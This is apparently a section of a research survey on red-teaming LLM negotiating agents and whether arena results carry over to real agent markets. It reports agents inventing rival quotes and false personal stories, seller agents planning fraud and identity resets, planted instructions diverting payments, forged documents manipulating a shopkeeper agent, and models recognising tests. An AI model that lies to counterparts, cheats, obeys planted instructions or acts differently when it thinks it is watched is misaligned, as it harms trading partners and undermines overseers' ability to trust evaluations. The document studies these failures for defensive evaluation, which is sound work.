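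The calculation is valid only if the instruction never makes the supplier less likely to invent a deadline and affects the purchasing agent only through invented deadlines. If the instruction also makes the supplier ruder, and the rudeness provokes the purchasing agent to lie, the 20-point estimate is too high.

These are the three estimates for the scheduling negotiation, as changes in the counterpart's score:

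| Instruction | Effect of assigning it | Effect among runs that attempted it | Complier average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | −0.007 | +0.021 | −0.010 |
| Deception | +0.282 | +0.273 | +0.470 |
| Coercion | +0.044 | −0.119 | +0.102 |

Whether coercion appears to help or hurt the counterpart depends on which runs are compared with the baseline. The counterpart did worse than the baseline in runs with threats, but slightly better overall when all runs with the instruction to coerce are counted. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never made threats, so the runs with threats come mostly from the other four models.

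The second assumption fails for deception and coercion, so although their complier averages look large, Smith and colleagues do not interpret them as effects of lying or threatening. Deception runs without a lie and coercion runs without a threat scored at least as far above the baseline as runs with one. A likely reason is the instruction to hold out for the preferred slot, which could improve the result without any lie.

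Both estimates that use attempts also depend on identifying those attempts correctly, which is difficult. The researchers had people check a sample of 300 transcripts from the scheduling and approval experiments. On questions such as whether the counterpart had made a threat, the people agreed with the automated scorer 75 per cent of the time and with each other only 68 per cent. The effect of assigning the instruction does not depend on these labels, so a tester should report it first and treat the other two estimates as supplementary.

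### A hotel market whose safeguards seemed to work

An unnoticed difference between the two conditions can produce most of an apparent effect. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, found this when they audited their own simulation, in which buyer and seller agents negotiate over hotel rooms with extras such as breakfast or a view. They tested whether two marketplace rules improved the outcome. One rule blocked questions about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives. The other stopped the seller from forcing extras into the basic package.

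The first results were clearly positive. However, the sellers under the rules had also used a different offer format, which listed the extras separately and let a program choose the best combination for the buyer. Sellers without the rules made a single offer that the buyer could only take or leave. Zhu and Chang ran the test again with one format and one method of choosing for everybody. The table gives the change in welfare, the buyer's and seller's gains added together:

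| Model playing both sides | Original test | Same offer format | 95% interval with the same format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

The gain almost disappeared for the smallest model and became a loss for the middle one. It hardly changed for the largest, but its interval includes zero. Each figure comes from 30 buyers, with one negotiation per buyer and condition, so much of what remains could still be due to chance.

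To see how much chance mattered, the researchers took the four buyers with the largest gains in the 14B test and ran three new negotiations for each buyer in each condition. The average gain fell from 229 to 37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3. Differences between repeated runs of the same negotiation made up 49.9 per cent of the total variation, although the researchers had set the models to produce fairly predictable text. Some fall was likely because they had picked these four buyers for their extreme results, and for the same reason the 49.9 per cent does not describe the other buyers.

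The sellers did not respond to their instructions as intended either. A seller with the standard "self-interested" prompt earned 57.5 on average. With a prompt that pressed harder for profit, it asked more questions about the buyer's limits but earned only 33.8. The researchers therefore could not confirm that their seller was pursuing profit, though six negotiations per prompt are too few to show that pressing for profit backfires.

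### Four checks for a manipulative counterpart

From this audit, Zhu and Chang derive four checks that a simulated market should pass before anyone draws conclusions about a policy. All four can be adapted to a test with a hostile supplier:

| Check | What it requires | How to apply it to the hostile supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive validity | The agent responds to its stated goal | Give mild, standard and strong instructions to manipulate, and check that the number of false claims rises |
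| Protocol isolation | Only the intended treatment differs between conditions | Give both suppliers the same message format, tools, turn limit and scoring program |
| Stochastic stability | The effect is larger than the variation between repeated runs | Average the repeated runs of each negotiation before comparing the suppliers |
| Complete accounting | The report includes deals closed and both sides' gains | Add broken commitments to these, and record them separately |

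Without the first check, a tester could conclude that an agent is robust when the manipulator was just weak. The averaging in the third check prevents false precision. Ten negotiations run 100 times each produce 1,000 runs but cover only ten situations, and another ten might give a different result.

Complete accounting matters because a change in price only moves money between the two sides. If the purchasing agent lies to lower the price from $79 to $55, the supplier loses the $24 that the company gains.

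Zhu and Chang call a result *invalid* when they know the design was faulty, and *inconclusive* when the design was sound but the evidence is too weak. Their original result is invalid because of the offer formats. The repeated test is inconclusive, and they stress that this is not evidence that the marketplace rules fail. By the same standard, the scheduling experiment's comparison of coercion with the other two conditions is invalid, because the message limits differed.

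They also tested the scoring with programmed sellers whose behaviour they knew. One always maximised profit, and the other forced buyers to take extras worth less than they cost to provide. The marketplace rules gave buyers a gain of 44.0 in both cases, but total welfare fell by 24.5 with the profit maximiser and rose by 18.7 with the other seller. So the scoring could detect a benefit from the rules when there was one.

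A test of commitments can include similar controls. The tester could write one purchasing agent that invents a quote whenever the supplier mentions a deadline, and another that invents quotes at random in 10 per cent of negotiations. A sound test should show that false deadlines have a large effect on the first agent and no effect on the second.

Zhu and Chang used only small models from one older family, with the same model on both sides, and stronger models might follow a profit instruction better. But the checks don't depend on the model, and the difference in offer formats would have distorted the comparison whichever model they used.

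### A language model or a program as the counterpart

When a language model plays the supplier, two purchasing agents never face exactly the same opponent, because the model responds to each differently and partly at random. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that either side could have caused a bad result in such a test. Their benchmark, *TERMS-Bench* (2026), uses a program as the counterpart, so the tester knows exactly how the counterpart decides.

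Before each negotiation, the program draws a reservation value, a level of urgency and a stance, which can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Formulas then determine whether it accepts an offer, walks away or makes a new one. Leaving out a small random term, its new offer is:

new offer = last offer − λ × (last offer − reservation value)

For example, if λ is 0.2, a supplier that last asked for $95 and can go down to $40 would next ask for 95 − 0.2 × (95 − 40) = $84. Urgent and conciliatory suppliers have a higher λ, and aggressive ones have a lower λ. λ also drops after the buyer makes a large concession, so a buyer that concedes quickly gets less in return. A language model, GPT-5.2, puts the program's decisions into words but does not influence them.

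All 13 models in the study played the same 1,800 negotiations, with the same hidden values and random numbers. Most models got their smallest share of the surplus against the adversarial version of the counterpart. This version is more often aggressive, punishes concessions more heavily and uses pressuring language. Because these all change at once, the smaller share can't be attributed to the language alone.

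Other versions of the counterpart allow a cleaner comparison because they come in pairs that follow the same price formulas, and only one of each pair reveals its stance through the tone of its messages. All 13 models got a smaller share of the surplus against the counterpart that revealed its stance, with losses ranging from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. For four of the models, the individual difference is too small to be certain, but the pattern across all 13 is very unlikely to be chance. Because the price formulas were the same, the difference must have originated in the messages.

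This control makes the test less realistic. The program can't invent a new story, and its price formulas have no term for what the buyer claims. The purchasing agent could not lower the price by inventing a rival quote, so it would have little reason to lie, and a low break rate would be weak evidence of honesty. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose diagnostic control over realism, and they leave studies with people for later. When they replaced the artificial prices with those of 831 Amazon products, the ranking of eleven models stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.90). But the counterpart still followed the same formulas, so this does not test whether real sellers behave like the program.

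A language model can improvise, and a real supplier's agent would probably run on one, but it may still be unrealistic, especially as a stand-in for a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models playing customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models were more cooperative than the people and pushed back less often when something went wrong. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), the simulated customer in one standard benchmark cannot decline its starting goal, so such a test could not show whether a seller's agent would lose the customer.

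The model that plays the counterpart also affects the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), GPT-4o served simulated customers, and its success rate differed by nearly 9 points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. A tester who used different models for the baseline supplier and the hostile one could mistake a gap of that size for an effect of manipulation.

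A tester can use a language model to discover manipulative messages and a program to measure their effect, since each is better at that task. Once a language-model supplier has found a false deadline that seems to work, a program can send that message at a fixed point in half of the negotiations and a neutral message in the other half, with the same price formula in both. Liu's benchmark, described earlier, already combines scripted concessions with varying messages. The tester can then repeat the test with several language models as the supplier to see whether the effect survives in a less controlled conversation.

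### Small changes in wording

Even with a perfect baseline, the result may hold only for the exact prompts the tester wrote. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the table near the beginning. Every player's persona described it as strategic and out to maximise its payoff. The researchers presented this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

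When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The largest gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms also made GPT-5.2 cooperate more. Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds had little effect, usually less than 10 points. A tester therefore can't assume that every detail matters equally, or that a detail harmless for one model will be harmless for another.

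These were changes to the players' own prompts, and no player had promised to cooperate. For the purchasing agent, if the hostile supplier's instructions are a bullet list and the baseline supplier's are a paragraph, part of the measured effect could come from the format. Using the same layout and similar length for both removes the most obvious difference.

The tester also needs to vary the wording of the purchasing agent's own instructions, because a thousand runs with a single version would give a precise answer that might apply only to that wording. The tester could write five versions of the rule against invented quotes, run both suppliers against each, and report the effect for every version. If the adversarial supplier adds between 15 and 25 percentage points to the break rate in all five versions, the effect is robust. If it adds 40 points in one version and none in the others, the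 conclusion should be limited to that version.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it can tell that the negotiation is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed the models transcripts of both and asked questions about which was which. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest.

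An agent that recognizes a test could bias the result in either direction. It might keep its promises because it believes someone is watching, or break them because it believes nobody real will be harmed. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a simulated market in which Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes considered what punishment the simulation might contain.

A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same when they remark on being tested as when they don't. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a more cautious outside evaluator, which declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

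A baseline helps with this problem if the agent is equally suspicious in both conditions. Suppose suspicion lowers its rate of lying by 5 percentage points in both. Both rates are then too low, but the difference between them is still correct. But manipulation can itself make a test obvious. A buyer that demands a ransom for coffee beans looks far more artificial than one that asks for a discount. If the agent becomes suspicious only of the strange buyer and then behaves especially well, the test will underestimate what a more believable manipulator could do.

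Smith and colleagues gave their agents neutral job titles to make the setting less artificial, but they did not otherwise control for test recognition. A tester can check for it with Li and colleagues' method. After the negotiations, the tester shows the agent's model the transcripts from both conditions and asks whether each came from a test. Both suppliers should run on the same model for this check as well, because the model that wrote a real-use transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in these judgments.

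If the model picks out the hostile negotiations much more often than the baseline ones, the tester should make the supplier's story more believable and repeat the comparison. Similar rates would be reassuring, but they can't prove that the agent treated the negotiations as real.

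## Whether results carry over to deployed agent markets

Even an agent that takes every test negotiation for a real one may meet different suppliers and different rules once it is buying for a company. Suppose the purchasing agent invents a rival quote in 10 per cent of its arena negotiations with a hostile supplier. The prediction that it will do the same in 10 per cent of its real negotiations with hostile suppliers rests on four premises:

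1. The deployed agent behaves like the tested one, although its model, instructions, tools or memory may have changed.
2. Real suppliers' agents are about as skilled and persistent as the test supplier.
3. Lying, overpaying and walking away have the same consequences in the market as in the arena.
4. One negotiation does not affect another, so failures add up in the market as they do across separate test runs.

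Red-teaming results can support weaker conclusions about a deployed market even if the measured failure rates don't carry over. One reproducible case is enough to show that a failure can happen there, provided the same conditions can arise. An arena's ranking of two agents can also be correct even if both of their measured failure rates are wrong.

A company that wants to know its losses needs one more figure, which no arena can supply:

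expected loss per negotiation = share of negotiations with an attack × success rate of an attack × average loss per success

If 5 per cent of suppliers try a false deadline, the trick works 20 per cent of the time and each success costs the company $15, it loses an average of 0.05 × 0.2 × 15 = $0.15 per negotiation. If 60 per cent of suppliers try it, the loss rises to $1.80, although the agent's arena score hasn't changed. Multiplying only the first two factors gives the rate of broken commitments caused by attacks, which rises from 1 to 12 per cent if the same figures apply.

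### Four hundred agents in a simulated market

Most of the arenas described so far contain two agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) has 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. A customer's agent searches for a restaurant or a building contractor, questions the businesses, receives proposals and pays. An order is worth twice the usual price of its items if the customer gets every item and amenity on its list, and nothing otherwise. For example, a customer who pays $18 for a meal that usually costs $20 gains $40 − $18 = $22, but loses the $18 if the restaurant lacks the parking the customer requested.

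To test manipulation, the researchers changed how a business described itself. An honest description served as the control. The others contained invented awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or planted instructions, which came in a mild and a strong form.

The results depended heavily on the customers' model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely resisted them, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the strong planted instructions in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, planted instructions often diverted every payment to the manipulative business. Invented awards and reviews also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. A company that tests its purchasing agent on one model and deploys it on another therefore can't rely on the first premise. The replay experiment described earlier supports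 this, since attacks saved from one model mostly failed against others.

These results provide less evidence about the second premise. The businesses never revised their descriptions based on what worked, and Bansal and colleagues describe the market as static. They counted payments, and the customers' agents had made no commitments to the businesses.

A buyer in a market can go elsewhere, which might protect it better than a two-party arena does. But depending on the model and the market, the agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, so a supplier could gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal. A companion test of search rankings used three identical businesses. If the proposals were equally similar, the customers lost nothing by accepting the first one, and the result shows only a risky habit.

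In the experiment on the number of search results, the agents were no harder to exploit when they had more suppliers to choose from. Raising the number from 3 to 100 did reduce customers' total gains, by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

### Real goods and unequal agents

The restaurants and contractors in that market were invented, whereas Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market with real goods, which the company ran in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then traded for them in the company's chat system. Each person had a $100 budget, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Afterwards people exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and 19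 ping-pong balls.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and carried out the trades from only one. In that version and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the remaining two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know which version was real, and goods changed hands only after the bargaining had ended. The other three versions are therefore probably as informative as the real one about how the agents bargained.

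People represented by Opus closed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was 12 to 13 per cent of the average price, $20.05. Anthropic estimated these price effects from all four versions, and warns that the estimates may be too large if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

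The people who got worse deals did not seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed versions and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance. A company that waits for complaints about its purchasing agent could miss losses of this size.

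Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, which had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold or what they paid as buyers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. With only 69 people, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest effect.

Project Deal was not designed to be adversarial, so its results don't show that hostile instructions do little harm in real markets. The participants were colleagues, and one asked for an agent that would come across as nice. An instruction to "negotiate hard" is also much weaker than a prompt that a search has selected for its profitability.

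One agent in the project also told another that it had been busy moving into a new home. Price records would not reveal this false statement. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person online. If the agent had been instructed to deal honestly, it would have broken that commitment without any pressure from a counterpart.

### A shopkeeper with hostile customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) included adversarial counterparts, which Project Deal lacked. In this experiment, a modified version of Claude runs a small office shop, setting prices, choosing stock and dealing with customers by chat. In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, employees talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. Anthropic found that it did not reliably learn from such mistakes.

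For the second phase, the company moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave the shopkeeper better tools, made it research costs before quoting a price, and added a second agent as its manager. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the manager contributed less than that figure suggests, because refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and it approved lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many blind spots.

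Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation, and employees still found ways to exploit the shopkeeper. One of them claimed, without evidence, that a department had voted on a name for the manager. The shopkeeper believed this, became confused about what the vote was for, and announced that another employee was now the chief executive. The agent's good results with ordinary customers were therefore a poor predictor of how it would treat hostile ones.

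The hardest test took place in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, whose account To Vima republished. Nearly 70 journalists joined the shop's chat. One needed more than 140 messages to persuade the first version of the shopkeeper, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, to give its stock away for a day. Another then invented a company rule, and the shopkeeper cut every price to zero. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The second version, which ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had a manager, resisted at first but gave in when a journalist produced forged documents in which a board had suspended all sales for profit.

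The forgery is a real case of a counterpart lying about a release. The shopkeeper broke its principal's instruction to make a profit when it gave the stock away, but it did not break a cooperative commitment, because charging for snacks was not a commitment it had made for the customers' benefit.

This is strong evidence that the second premise can fail. The profit search described earlier allowed ten turns per game, and a counterpart with ten turns can't do what the journalist did with 140 messages. A short negotiation would also never reveal another possible weakness. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that the long history may itself have weakened the shopkeeper by filling the limited amount of text the model can consider.

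The newsroom losses are still a poor guide to how the purchasing agent would perform. The newsroom counterparts were people, many of them playing for fun, and the model had fewer safeguards than the public Claude models. A supplier's agent might be less inventive than a journalist, but it would have a lasting financial motive and could target thousands of buyers at once.

### Reputation and deposits

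Real markets usually punish cheating in some way, and many arenas don't. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, measured how much this matters. GPT-4o agents bought and sold goods of high or low quality at fixed prices, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. In one version of the market, buyers' ratings were the only protection. In the other, sellers could also stake a deposit on a claim about quality, and a buyer who successfully challenged the claim received the deposit. The incentives for selling one item were:

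| What the seller does | Seller's profit |
|---|---|
| Advertises low quality and delivers it | $1 |
| Advertises high quality and delivers it | $4 |
| Advertises high quality, delivers low and keeps the money | $6 |
| Does the same with an $8 deposit and loses a challenge | 6 − 8 = −$2 |

If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *q*, a seller who posts a deposit and cheats earns 6 − 8*q* dollars on average. This is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once *q* exceeds 1/4, so deposits can deter cheating even if most buyers never challenge. A challenge costs $1 and recovers $8, so a cheated buyer who challenges gains $3 instead of losing $4.

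These are the averages over five runs of each version:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Fraudulent share of sales | 12.8% | 3.0% |
| Buyers' gains | 776 | 1,485 |
| Sellers' profits | 1,234 | 1,625 |

The fall in fraud is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the number of fraudulent sales varied so much between runs. Unlike most market simulations, this one measures how often agents made false claims to the other side, as well as how much money changed hands. Nobody was manipulating the sellers, so the figures describe baseline conduct. The third premise matters because the same model cheated far less often under different rules. An arena without deposits would exaggerate how often these sellers would cheat in a market with deposits.

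The researchers also put sellers under financial pressure, and deposits did not help in every case. With deposits, fraudulent sales fell to zero when the platform raised its fees and to 1.0 when sellers were in debt. In a price war, they averaged 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference too small to mean much.

Fraudulent sales with ratings alone fell from 45.8 in the main experiment to between 7.4 and 9.8 in the pressure tests, a bigger change that went almost unexplained. The pressure tests also let sellers talk to each other. Because financial pressure should encourage fraud, the conversations may have reduced it, but the researchers made both changes at once, so their effects can't be separated. As with the offer format in the hotel-market audit, a secondary feature of the arena may have mattered more than the rule under study.

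Ratings also have a weakness that real markets share. When the researchers asked sellers about their plans in the market without deposits, every seller intended to cheat near the end, when bad ratings could no longer hurt it. About 63 per cent intended to return under a new identity. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay that found similar behaviour in people, with negative feedback rising by 44 per cent before sellers left the site.

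An earlier experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers also found that sellers cheated when ratings were the only deterrent, and that deposits reduced the cheating. This agreement gives more confidence in the direction of the effect, but a comparison between two experiments can't show how well either would predict fraud in a working market.

Rules that work for people may also work less well for agents. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) used language models to repeat a 1962 experiment in which 11 buyers and 11 sellers make open offers to each other for five rounds. Each trader knows only its own reservation value, but human traders quickly settled near $2.00, the price that balances supply and demand. By the fifth round, the typical deviation from that price was 3.5 per cent for people, 11.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6 per cent for GPT-5.4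 and 28.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two larger models also missed about 30 per cent of the available surplus in that round. A company therefore shouldn't assume that competition will get its agent a fair price because it usually does for human buyers.

### Failures that spread between agents

The fourth premise fails if one agent's mistake causes another's. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents could post in a forum, message each other, trade goods and vote on each other's reputation.

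In one test, the researchers sent a single agent a message asking for private data and telling it to pass the request on. The message reached all six agents in the test, and all of them complied. It then kept circulating for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls, which the victims' principals would have had to pay for. Testing the agents separately would have shown that each could be made to comply, but not that messaging one was enough to compromise all six.

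Huang and colleagues later summarised this work as showing that models which resist attacks in a market can still struggle in a network, but the evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. They describe messages spreading through more than 100 agents. In the original account, the whole platform had more than 100 agents, and the message reached a group of six. The platform ran GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models but no Claude agents, so the researchers did not retest Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant model in *Magentic Marketplace*. GPT-4.1 had also resisted most tactics there, but the researchers don't identify which models the six agents used.

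The researchers also attacked the platform's reputation system. They got one agent to post a false accusation against another and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented further evidence. In a separate test, three accounts controlled by the attacker vouched for each other, and many agents that tried to check a claim accepted their word. Some refused. Resistance also spread between agents when one agent's post about privacy helped others turn down attacks that had worked before.

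Contact between buyers can also make a faked default harder to detect. Even a purchasing agent that asks other buyers before withdrawing from a deal can be misled, because several of them might repeat a lie spread by a rival supplier. The agent needs to check a source that the rival can't alter, such as the marketplace's delivery records. An arena with a single supplier can't test whether the agent would do this.

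### Live agent commerce in 2026

Markets with agents on both sides were still rare in late 2026. Choudary's *Agents* (2026) describes consumers' buying agents as a new class of product that could lead to direct dealing with sellers' agents. In one early example, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX was opening a market where agents hire each other and settle payments on their own, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

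AI bots have already accidentally steered shoppers towards online shops that scammers created, according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026). This deception happens before any bargaining starts, so a test that begins with the first offer would miss it. Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reports that a coalition of global banks fears the agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. These reports show that the risk is real, but they give no failure rate to compare with an arena score.

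Safeguards are developing at the same time. Bansal and colleagues describe a payment protocol for agents that Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for payments that an agent starts. AI companies are also working together on shared protocols for agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026). A mandate that capped the purchasing agent's price at $80 could block a payment of $95, but it would not block one of $79, even if the agent had lied to the supplier.

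The rules on recourse are less settled. In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* advised consumers on how to protect themselves from unwanted purchases by AI. Anthropic wrote in its account of Project Deal that policy and legal frameworks for agents that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

None of these studies and reports compares agents' scores in an adversarial arena with their losses in a real market, so how accurately the scores predict the losses is unknown. Project Vend comes close to allowing the comparison, because Andon Labs built both the real shop's infrastructure and Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. Anthropic remarks that simulations "only get you so far", but does not compare the shop's results with the simulation's.

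### Why an arena can overstate or understate the risk

The differences between arenas and markets push the forecast in both directions:

| Difference | Likely error in the arena's forecast |
|---|---|
| Real suppliers can lose their reputation or a deposit | Too high |
| Real buyers may get refunds or dispute a payment | Too high for lost money |
| Companies can cap spending or have a person approve large orders | Too high for lost money |
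| Suppliers can rehearse offline against the same model | Too low |
| One successful message can reach many buyers | Too low |
| An agent deals with many suppliers, and one attack may be enough | Too low for the risk of at least one failure |

Whether a test overstates or understates the danger from a supplier depends on the supplier. An established firm that has staked a deposit and wants repeat business has good reason not to cheat, so a test with a ruthless counterpart probably overstates the danger. A seller that can return under a new name has little to lose by cheating. If it has also practised on the purchasing agent's model, a test with an unprepared counterpart probably understates the danger.

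The safeguards also protect money better than they protect commitments. A refund can undo a $15 overpayment, but if the purchasing agent invents a rival quote, the supplier may never find out, and a spending limit won't catch a lie that saves the company money. An arena could therefore overstate a company's financial losses but accurately estimate, or even underestimate, how often its agent breaks its word.

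Unnoticed losses also make the comparison harder. The Haiku users in Project Deal would have filed few complaints, so a tester who compared arena losses with complaints would conclude that the arena overestimated losses, even if its estimates were exactly right.

### What a transfer study would measure

A convincing study would run the same agents, with the same models, instructions, tools and memory, in an arena and in a real market. It would need many agents that differ widely in robustness, because a correlation across a handful could easily be chance. The researchers would publish the arena scores and the predictions based on them before the market opened.

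In the market, researchers would assign agents to buyers at random, as Anthropic did with Opus and Haiku. They would also need to know which negotiations contained an attack. To find out, they could place test suppliers among the real ones, some manipulative and some ordinary, with the participants' consent and a promise to repay any losses. Comparing results from the two kinds of test supplier would show the effect of manipulation in the field. The real suppliers would show how often counterparts attack in practice, which the arena can't show.

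The researchers would then record money and commitments separately. For money, they would compare each price with the buyer's best alternative at that moment, whether or not anyone complained. For commitments, they would check the agent's statements against independent records. For example, if the purchasing agent claims to have a $50 quote, a log of every offer it has received would show whether that is true. To count broken promises, they would also need records of deliveries, payments and valid releases.

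Measuring rare failures requires a large study. If all 186 deals in a market the size of Project Deal had contained an attack, and attacks worked 0.5 per cent of the time, as the coffee-bean tactics did against GPT-5, the chance of seeing no losses would be 0.995^186, or about 39 per cent. Estimating a success rate of 0.5 per cent to within a quarter of a percentage point takes roughly 3,000 attacked negotiations for each agent.

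If agents with worse arena scores also did worse in the market, that would justify using the scores to choose between agents. The predicted rates could be used to estimate losses if they matched the observed rates. In a further experiment, researchers would give half of the deployed agents a defence that had improved their arena scores and check whether those agents then broke fewer commitments in the market than the other half. They would have to repeat the comparison after a few months, once suppliers had time to adapt to the defence.
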